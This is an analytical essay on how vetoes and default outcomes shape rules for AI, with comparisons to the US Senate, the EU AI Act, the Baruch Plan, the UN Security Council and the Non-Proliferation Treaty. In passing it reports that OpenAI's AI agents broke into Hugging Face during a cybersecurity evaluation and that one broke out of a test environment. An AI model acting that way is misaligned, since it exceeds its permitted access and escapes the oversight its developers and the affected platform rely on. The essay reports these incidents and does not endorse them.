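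The Senate relies on unanimous consent because its normal procedure is slow. The majority leader must find time for a bill, opponents can filibuster both the motion to take it up and the bill itself, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow each successful vote to end debate. Unanimous consent skips these steps, but it makes every senator a veto player who can object without giving a reason or winning a vote.

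After an objection blocks passage by unanimous consent, the Senate can still take up the bill in the ordinary way. But Warner, whose party was in the minority, would have needed Thune to schedule it and probably 60 votes to end debate. Congress was about to leave until after the election, so one objection was enough to keep the law unchanged for weeks.

Cruz's objection to Warner's bill that day protected developers from a new federal requirement, while the standstill he complained about protected state laws from his own attempt to override them. The objection also suited his negotiating position, since Democrats would have had less reason to accept preemption if a safety bill had passed alone.

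### Who gains while the bills wait

The table lists the bills by who wants them and who benefits if Congress does not pass them.

| Proposal | Who wants it | Who gains from delay | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Republican leaders and business groups that fear a patchwork | States with AI laws and the people those laws protect | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
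| FRONTIER Act | Its six sponsors, and developers that want one national standard | States that want stricter laws; large developers that would avoid outside assessment | No committee vote by September |
| Senate draft | Cruz and Thune for one national standard, Klobuchar for government testing | States; developers that would avoid the duty of care | Talks stalled |
| Warner's bill | Warner and others who want access to models before release | Developers that prefer to control that access | Cruz's objection |

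The largest developers appear on both sides. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that Trump and Congress were in less of a hurry than the executives. A company may sincerely want federal rules and still profit from their absence. It may also want them mainly because they would replace state laws. Public appeals for regulation are consistent with either motive. A better test is whether a company supports a bill that adds federal duties and leaves state laws alone.

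Before the election, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) expected Congress to pass at most a fairly toothless measure on the electricity costs of AI. Following the November results, Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will still need some Republican senators and Trump's signature to impose new federal duties. Republicans who want preemption will need at least 16 Democratic senators, up from seven in the outgoing Senate, as well as a majority in a Democratic House. Preemption without substantial federal duties therefore cannot pass for now. Congress could pass federal duties without preemption, but Trump could veto them.

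Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January, and their sponsors must start again. Cruz will also lose his committee chair, so he will no longer be able to schedule or cancel the committee's votes, but he can still object to requests for unanimous consent.

Democrats already have proposals. In October the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress even while the White House was welcoming them (Gold 2026, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*). The industry can still count on the vetoes to stop a bill it strongly opposes, but only if Trump or 41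 senators oppose it too.

### Existing law still applies

Even without a federal AI statute, developers are still subject to other laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five AI developers in San Francisco to stop them from building more advanced models. Their suit relied on California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported.

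Federal agencies can also use older powers. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The commission used its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, which is not specific to AI.

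Such cases usually begin after something has gone wrong, which limits how well they can replace safety rules. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a $100 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is $200 million, so a developer that would have to pay in full should take the precaution. But if the developer could pay at most $3 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss is only $60 million, and skipping the precaution is cheaper. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. It matters most for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed what a company could pay.

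Officials can also restrict developers informally. In June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By August, ARI was complaining that the administration regularly prevented releases on "unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, developers had less freedom in practice than they had under statute. The FRONTIER Act would make the secretary's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would give government a new power over developers but also protect them from a less accountable one. That gives developers a reason to want the bill and an administration that likes its discretion a reason to prefer delay.

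### When doing nothing brings the rules into force

In the European Union, companies that wanted to delay new AI requirements needed legislators to pass another law. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Many of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

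The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and a large majority of national governments both had to approve it, so supporters of the original timetable could have kept it by blocking the change.

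The fallback helps explain why they did not. The technical standards companies were expected to use to show compliance were not ready, so without a postponement companies would have faced duties they did not know how to meet. As in Oregon's school elections, an unattractive fallback made people more willing to accept a proposal. The amendment also offered people who wanted stricter rules a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people.

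The postponement gave companies an extra 16 months for the first group of duties and 12 for the second. It did not cover the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August as planned. The high-risk duties still have a start date, so companies that want another delay will have to win another vote.

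## Nuclear weapons: rules written after some states already had the bomb

The European Union could set a date on which its AI rules would start unless legislators acted, but no legislature has that power over every country. By default, international law generally lets a state build any weapon it has not agreed to give up, so controlling a weapon requires the consent of the states that might build it. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with such weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. During those four years, the failure to reach an agreement preserved the American monopoly but also allowed the Soviet Union to develop its own bomb.

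### Who would go first?

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. The American representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan that June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest.

The controls would come into force in stages. One of the authority's first tasks would be to find out how much uranium and thorium each country had. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share everything it knew about producing them, but only after a control system was in "effective operation" and punishments for violators were ready. Baruch gave no date for this.

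Baruch also wanted to change how the UN would punish violators. The UN Charter let any of the Security Council's five permanent members veto sanctions, but he said that on atomic matters there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

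*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds a "hidden U.S. veto" in the plan's stages, because the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources early, while the United States could still abandon the plan after giving up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism in 1946. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. *Pravda* asked why Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that inspectors would locate targets for an attack.

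At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko said that the plan sought a monopoly "for one country" and that some people were using continued bomb production to put political pressure on others. He had offered an alternative five days after Baruch's speech, and he quoted its terms at the Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). States would promise not to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish violators.

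| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| An early step | The authority surveys every country's uranium and thorium | States ban atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After international control is working | Within three months |
| Who punishes violators | The UN, with no veto | Each state under its own laws, and the Security Council with the veto |
| Who is better placed if the process stops halfway | The United States, which still has bombs and knows more about Soviet resources | The Soviet Union, which has revealed little and faces no American bombs |

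The Soviet plan would have preserved the Soviet Union's secrecy, its veto and the advantage of its large army in Europe. It would also have made a hidden bomb programme hard to detect. In November 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system. Gromyko later accepted that inspectors could settle some matters by majority vote, as long as sanctions still needed the agreement of all five permanent members.

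Because both plans were supposed to end with no country owning atomic bombs, much of the dispute was about who would take the first risk. Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 6 if the American plan were completed, but lose 4 if it opened its territory and the United States then backed out. It should accept only if it thought the chance of American compliance was above 40 percent. Suppose the United States would gain 5 if the Soviet plan were completed, but lose 10 if it destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union secretly built some. It should accept only if it thought the chance of Soviet compliance was above two-thirds. Two governments that distrusted each other could therefore both want the final result and still reject each other's order of steps.

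### A quarrel about the wrong veto

The negotiators spent much of their time on the Security Council veto. Gromyko objected that dropping the veto meant assuming that the great powers might break the agreement. That was reasonable to assume, since they were the countries most able to build a bomb. But Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the issue hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Council's voting rules were. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch stressed the veto issue so heavily in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

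In December 1946 ten members of the Commission approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan also needed the Security Council's approval, but the Council did not adopt it, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Although a veto could stop the agreement, neither government could use one to stop the other's bomb programme.

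Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted to keep their country's bombs because it had sent most of its troops home. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

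Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons for other powerful technologies. When an invention is frightening, people can seriously support proposals that would normally seem naive, but that support may not last. Baruch backed international control only on terms that required little of his own country. Even a well-drafted agreement may not resolve the dilemma of inspection, because an inspector who sees enough to reassure one side may also see enough to endanger the other.

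A leading country can also misjudge its lead. In 1944 two senior American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Officials who shared his confidence saw less reason to bargain while they were ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have been easier if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong, since each could then have given up something similar.

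They warn that this is a single case and that AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways. For example, private companies lead AI development, and compliance is probably harder to verify.

### The Security Council's five vetoes

Fifty countries signed the UN Charter, which created the veto, on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test. The five permanent members owed their position mainly to being on the winning side of the Second World War. Article 23 names them, and Article 27 requires their "concurring votes" for any decision that is not procedural. In practice an abstention does not count as a veto. A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto action against itself.

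Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the UN's members in the General Assembly, or at least 129 of 193 countries. Two-thirds must also ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. France could therefore keep its veto by refusing to ratify an amendment to end it, even if the other 192 countries ratified. Changes proposed by a special conference to review the Charter, under Article 109, would face the same ratification requirement. Article V of the US Constitution similarly protects representation in the Senate, because no state can lose its equal vote there without its consent.

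Smaller countries objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter. Australia proposed exempting the peaceful settlement of disputes from it and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The objectors' alternative to accepting the veto was to have no UN, and Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, made this point by tearing up a copy of the draft. He told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but that they would have torn up the Charter too.

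Members have enlarged the Council once. By 1963 the UN had more than twice its original 51 members, and many of the new ones were former colonies in Africa and Asia. The Assembly voted by 97 to 11 to expand the Council from 11 seats to 15. Of the permanent members, only the Republic of China, which then held China's seat, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the change by August 1965. They probably judged that blocking it would offend dozens of new countries, while accepting it would do them little harm, since it added only elected members and left every veto in place.

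In 2026 reform is stuck at an earlier stage, and after 17 rounds of talks members still have no agreed text to negotiate from. India, Brazil, Germany and Japan want more permanent and elected seats, and Open Magazine's *18 Years of Talks, No Reform* (2026) describes their latest joint appeal. IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reports that a group led by Italy and including Pakistan has blocked a negotiating text. India's ambassador complained that this group was treating consensus as a requirement, although the General Assembly's 2008 resolution asks only for the widest possible political acceptance. Italy and Pakistan have no veto under the Charter, but a custom of seeking consensus lets them stop Germany or India from gaining permanent seats.

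Permanent members have their own conditions for reform. Russia supports new seats for Asia and Africa but opposes any more for the West, according to *Масса вето* (Севрюк and Костина, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. The article expected more meetings on reform in December.

India also insists that new permanent members must have the veto for as long as it exists, since they would otherwise be "second-class" (The New Indian Express, *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be ‘second-class’*, 2026). The demand for equal status is fair, but meeting it would make the veto harder to abolish. If the Council gained six new permanent members and Article 108 stayed as it is, ending the veto would need the consent of 11 governments instead of five, and some of today's critics would be among those giving up a veto.

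### A cut-off date of 1 January 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Because the date had already passed, no other country could qualify by testing a bomb.

The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. In return, the five promise not to hand over weapons or help others build them, and every party keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

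These promises are not equally easy to enforce. As in the Baruch Plan, the countries without bombs give something up first. They have to comply as soon as they join, and inspectors check that they do. Article VI has no deadline and no inspectors. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty includes bringing disarmament talks to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding.

An amendment to the treaty needs the approval of a majority of its parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections. Even then, it binds only the countries that ratify it.

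The treaty's initial 25-year term gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage. In 1995 its parties could have renewed it for another fixed period and demanded progress on disarmament before the next renewal. Instead, they extended it indefinitely, alongside a set of commitments that included finishing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the test ban has never taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

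India has been the treaty's most persistent critic. It refused to sign, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". China first tested about two years before the treaty's cut-off date and India about seven years after it, so the treaty accepts China's arsenal but would require India to give up its own before joining. The objection has force, because the date of a country's first test doesn't show how responsibly its government behaves. But moving the cut-off would reward countries for building bombs and encourage others to try.

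Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons complain that they have kept their side of the bargain and the nuclear-weapon states have not. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have arsenals. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, and it took effect in 2021. Its supporters did not need the nuclear powers' consent to adopt it, but it binds only the countries that join, and no country with nuclear weapons has done so.

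### Would they have joined as equals?

Defenders of these privileges say powerful countries would not have joined without them, and a world without the UN or the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been more dangerous. The history of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, offers some support for the first claim. In 1933 its Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report condemning Japan's conduct in Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against but could not block the report because it was a party to the dispute. It then left the League.

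Connally's threat is weaker evidence, because a country that wants a privilege has good reason to threaten to walk out without it, as Delaware did at Philadelphia. The other delegates at San Francisco did not test whether he meant it. The failure of the Baruch Plan doesn't settle the question either. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, but Stalin would probably have rejected the plan anyway.

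The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised France and China as nuclear-weapon states from the start, but neither joined until 1992. Privilege was therefore not enough to bring them in, and the treaty operated for 22 years without them. It could hardly have operated without the United States and the Soviet Union, and neither showed any sign that it would join as a country without nuclear weapons.

The evidence that the alternatives were worse is better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, found that countries in the treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the greater likelihood that countries with little interest in them would join. American security guarantees and pressure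 on allies also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

The years without any agreement were also dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe describe American generals who favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint partly to a war-weary public, a shortage of bombs and poor intelligence about where to drop them.

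This is a good argument for preferring an unequal treaty to no treaty, but not for making the inequality permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely, but some of their allies objected. Both superpowers still joined in 1970, when the treaty guaranteed their status for only 25 years.

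## What a first mover in AI would gain from later vetoes

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, five countries had already tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty gave each of them a veto over amendments. No comparable treaty covers AI. If governments or developers agree on shared controls only after one of them has taken a clear lead, the vetoes in that agreement could protect the lead.

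The argument has five steps.

1. A developer or a state, the *first mover*, gains a lead in AI before any shared rules exist.
2. The lead lasts long enough to bring it wealth or power that its rivals can't match.
3. The others want shared rules and need the first mover to take part, so they give every party a veto over changes.
4. If the parties agree on nothing further, whoever owns the AI keeps what it earns.
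5. Sharing those gains is therefore a change, and the first mover can refuse it.

Giving every party the same veto favors the first mover, even though it looks even-handed, because the first mover is the party that prefers the outcome when nobody agrees.

### One veto and two defaults

Suppose three parties hold 7, 2 and 1 units of wealth, AI adds 90, and any deal about the 90 needs the consent of all three. If the 90 is divided in proportion to existing wealth unless all three agree otherwise, the largest party receives 63, and the three end up with 70, 20 and 10. If a common fund instead holds the 90 until all three agree how to divide it, and they agree on equal parts, each receives 30, and they end up with 37, 32 and 31. Each party has the same veto in both cases, but the largest ends up 33 units worse off under the second default.

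Under the first default, the total is fixed, so the two smaller parties cannot bargain for a better deal, just as the worker could not pay the workshop owner to open the common land. They have more to bargain with if a conflict would be destructive. If theft, sabotage or an arms race would destroy 30 percent of the total and leave the three with 49, 14 and 7, avoiding the conflict saves 30 units. Sharing those units equally gives them 59, 24 and 17. The smaller parties do better than under the first default, but the largest still has more than half.

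The equal split under the second default is also an assumption. While the fund stays locked, a party with 7 units can wait more comfortably than a party with 1. A standard solution to bargaining problems, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is the split that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. If each party cares about proportional growth in its wealth, so that going from 1 to 2 matters as much as going from 7 to 14, Nash's solution gives the largest party about 44 units rather than 37.

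| What happens to the 90 without an agreement | Largest party | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows existing shares | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| A common fund holds it, and the parties then split it equally | 37 | 32 | 31 |
| A common fund holds it, and waiting hurts the poorer parties more | 44.4 | 30.2 | 25.4 |

### Where the argument can fail

A first mover's lead in AI may not last. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, for example, lasted only four years. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists what might follow once somebody builds *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. One possibility is that not much happens, because competitors soon catch up and the effects arrive slowly.

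A short lead could still matter if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and the leader's newest model makes its research five times as fast. In the six months before the rival has an equally good model, the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old pace. The rival is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability is five times as large. Chip shortages or slow experiments could make the effect much smaller.

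Vetoes may also not help the leader, either because it is strong enough to ignore an agreement without one or because other countries can coerce it despite its veto. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that other countries could threaten war, or withhold components needed to make chips, to get access to the leading country's *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The argument therefore applies best when other countries can't force the leader to share but the leader still wants something from them.

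The argument also fits states better than companies. A state generally keeps what it has unless it agrees by treaty to give it up, but a legislature can tax a company's profits without the company's consent. An American developer benefits from the vetoes in Washington only if someone who holds one takes its side. MacAskill and Hadshar likewise consider a private company less likely than any other developer of AGI to become a de facto world government. Its own government starts with far more power, can monitor it, and can take it over. But a takeover would only move the lead from the company to its home country, and foreigners would then need that country's consent to get a share.

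### A ceiling on capability

Whether a first mover gains from inaction also depends on the kind of control. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits are meant to keep people in charge while AI continues to improve. They could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

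Suppose the leader is at 90 on a capability scale, its rival is at 70, and the ceiling is 100. If nobody can agree to raise the ceiling, the leader can gain only 10 more points while the rival can gain 30, so the lead disappears. Inaction favours the leader when there is no ceiling, but under a working ceiling it favours followers and people who want AI to develop more slowly.

The proposal is still far from a working limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind. When one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says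 came "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI suggests measuring models by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this and published the company's own scores. The following week, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores too and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity covers only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models learn to solve scientific problems and write code in a later stage, *reinforcement learning*. Kaplan thinks a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

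Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining scores but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

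A leader could therefore stay under the cap and still extend its lead. A developer that is unusually good at reinforcement learning would lose less from the cap than one that is unusually good at pretraining, so each company has a stake in how the cap is measured.

On Kaplan's reading of Pachocki's plan, each developer would adopt the common limits for itself, so none could veto a rival's decision to exceed them. The others could only criticise the rival or follow it, and the fear of falling behind would be as strong as before.

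### A licence to enter

Under a licensing system, a developer needs approval before it can train or release a frontier model. If officials approve some companies and then stop deciding on new applications, the companies that already have licences keep the market to themselves, like New York's taxi medallion owners. If every new model needs its own approval, delay also holds back the leader, although the leader can keep selling its existing models.

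Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports some controls of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on speed. The government could block a company from training a dangerous model, using it internally, or releasing it. Amodei also suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve later ones.

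If officials do nothing, the waiting period ends and the developer may proceed, whereas a company that needs a licence must keep waiting. The leader loses two or three months but can still proceed by default, unless an agency extends the period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would like a longer wait. It would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because it thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years and the American lead is much shorter.

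People often suspect a leading company of *regulatory capture*, or shaping rules for its own benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's calls for regulation have drawn this accusation. He believes a leading company can do more to pull competitors towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company can set a good example from second place, a point Amodei partly concedes.

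Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. In those areas, a first mover's allies in Congress could not block stricter state laws, so the first mover would have less control over the rules.

### A ban on copying leading models

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can let a follower catch up cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build a competitor. It is hard to tell how much of Chinese models' progress comes from copying, because companies such as DeepSeek have also published original research.

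The leader in AI needs a new rule to stop others from distilling its models. Until the American and Chinese governments agree on one, developers beyond the reach of American courts can keep copying, and the lead shrinks. But if both countries signed a ban that neither could change alone, the leader would then benefit from inaction.

There are reasons for a ban besides protecting profits. Developers have less reason to pay for expensive research if others can copy the results at once, and a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the leading developers trained their models on books and articles without asking the writers, which makes it harder for them to object to copying on principle.

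### A joint project with voting shares

Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, bases its model on Intelsat, an organisation that countries set up in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Other writers had used the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as models. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a better comparison because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

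MacAskill developed the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as more a work in progress than a finished proposal. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. Votes would be allocated by ownership, and the United States would hold 52 percent. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he explains that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. He also wants countries outside the project to gain from it, so they have less reason to steal model weights or start a race.

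The other members' power from their 48 percent would depend on the voting rule. If a simple majority could change the division of profits, the United States could do it alone. If a change needed two-thirds, either the United States or the other members together could block it, so the founding shares would last until the United States and enough of the other members agreed to change them. Countries outside the project would have no vote, and under a ban on training AI outside the project, they would depend on whatever the founding agreement promised them.

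| Control | Who gains if nobody adopts it | Who gains once it is in force and nobody can agree to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capability | The leader | Followers below the ceiling, and people who want slower progress |
| Licence to enter | New developers, and a leader that wants no checks | Existing licence holders |
| Ban on copying leading models | Followers | The leader |
| Joint project with fixed shares | Whichever country is ahead | Members, in proportion to their founding shares |

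The ban on copying alone would let the leader keep its lead, while the ceiling alone would let followers catch up. Each side therefore has a reason to accept the measure it dislikes in exchange for the one it wants, and to worry about which takes effect first.

### Who owns the gains to begin with?

Most proposals for AI controls concern safety and leave the division of the gains to existing law. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers make a binding promise in advance to give away part of any profit so large that it amounts to a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. For example, if world output is $100 trillion and a company has promised half of any profit above 1 percent of that, it would owe $1 trillion on a profit of $3 trillion.

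The promise makes sharing the default. The rest of the world no longer has to persuade the company to share, and the company needs a release from the promise to keep the money, so it matters a great deal who can grant that release. The clause offers no protection if the company's own board can repeal it. It also works only if courts can collect from a company that would by then be extraordinarily rich.

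In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the company that develops AGI, so that ownership spreads through familiar corporate law. People without savings could buy little, and those who already owned shares would keep them.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to this default. One wrote that the proposal seemed to legitimise giving founders and early investors extra influence over the future, or at least extremely high returns. Another would accept the model only if regulators made the company spend most of the investment on safety research, and if existing owners' shares were heavily diluted or redistributed. Dilution would hurt people who took a real risk when they invested, and the prospect of it could discourage later investors. But leaving the shares alone favours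 existing owners, for the reasons Hale gave about property in general.

### What a veto protects the others from

A veto that protects a leader's gains can also protect the other parties from the leader. Suppose the three parties in the example have 70, 20 and 10 units, and votes in proportion to their wealth. Under majority rule, the largest party could vote to take the other 30 units. If all three must consent, the other two can block this and keep what they have. A party with little power may reasonably prefer keeping 10 units securely to competing with stronger parties for all 100.

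Competition can provide some of the same protection as vetoes. Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A joint project with a monopoly would give up this protection, so the other members would need much stronger vetoes inside it.

Weak vetoes can also make everyone less safe. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examined cases in which any member of a group can take a step that affects them all. Suppose five well-meaning developers each consider releasing a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If any one of them can release it, the chance that somebody does is about 41 percent. If all five must agree, the chance falls to one in 100,000. Real developers share methods and information, so they would often make the same mistake, and requiring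 agreement would reduce the risk by less.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes when the system is beneficial. If each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 41 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore advise people in such situations to be less ready to act or obstruct alone.

These are strong reasons to give the weaker parties a veto over dangerous systems and over attempts to take what they have. But an agreement can require everyone's consent for some decisions and not others, so these reasons don't justify letting the leader keep all the gains by default.

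A veto over seizures also does not stop a lead from growing under the existing rules. Suppose the party with 70 units earns 30 percent a year and the other two earn 10 percent. After ten years, the leader's share of the total has risen from 70 percent to almost 93, although nobody has taken anything or changed a rule. The leader can veto a rule that would correct this drift.

### Better defaults

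Agreeing to share is easiest before anyone knows who will win. Suppose three equally placed developers each have a one in three chance of earning the whole 90. Promising to split it equally leaves each with the same 30 on average and removes a large risk. Once one of them has a 70 percent chance of winning, it can expect 63 on average, and the same promise would reduce that by 33.

That uncertainty may not last long. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Developers need such figures to set common limits, but the leader can also use them to see what it would give up by sharing.

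Whether an expiry date helps the leader depends on what expires. If a duty to share profits ends after ten years, the leader can wait and then refuse to renew it, as opponents of the enhanced health credits did. If the leader's extra votes end after ten years, it needs the others' consent to keep them. Parties that want to limit a first mover should therefore put the end date on its privileges and make its duties permanent.

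Scheduled renegotiation is a milder version, and Intelsat tried it. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes under an interim agreement, which called for recommendations on permanent terms by 1969. The interim terms were to continue until members replaced them, so the United States could have kept its position by refusing every alternative. It still accepted permanent terms, in force from 1973, that capped any member's vote at 40 percent. One likely reason is that an international satellite network is of little use without ground stations in other countries. A country with AGI might need its partners less, so a date for new talks would put less pressure on it unless the old terms also lapsed.

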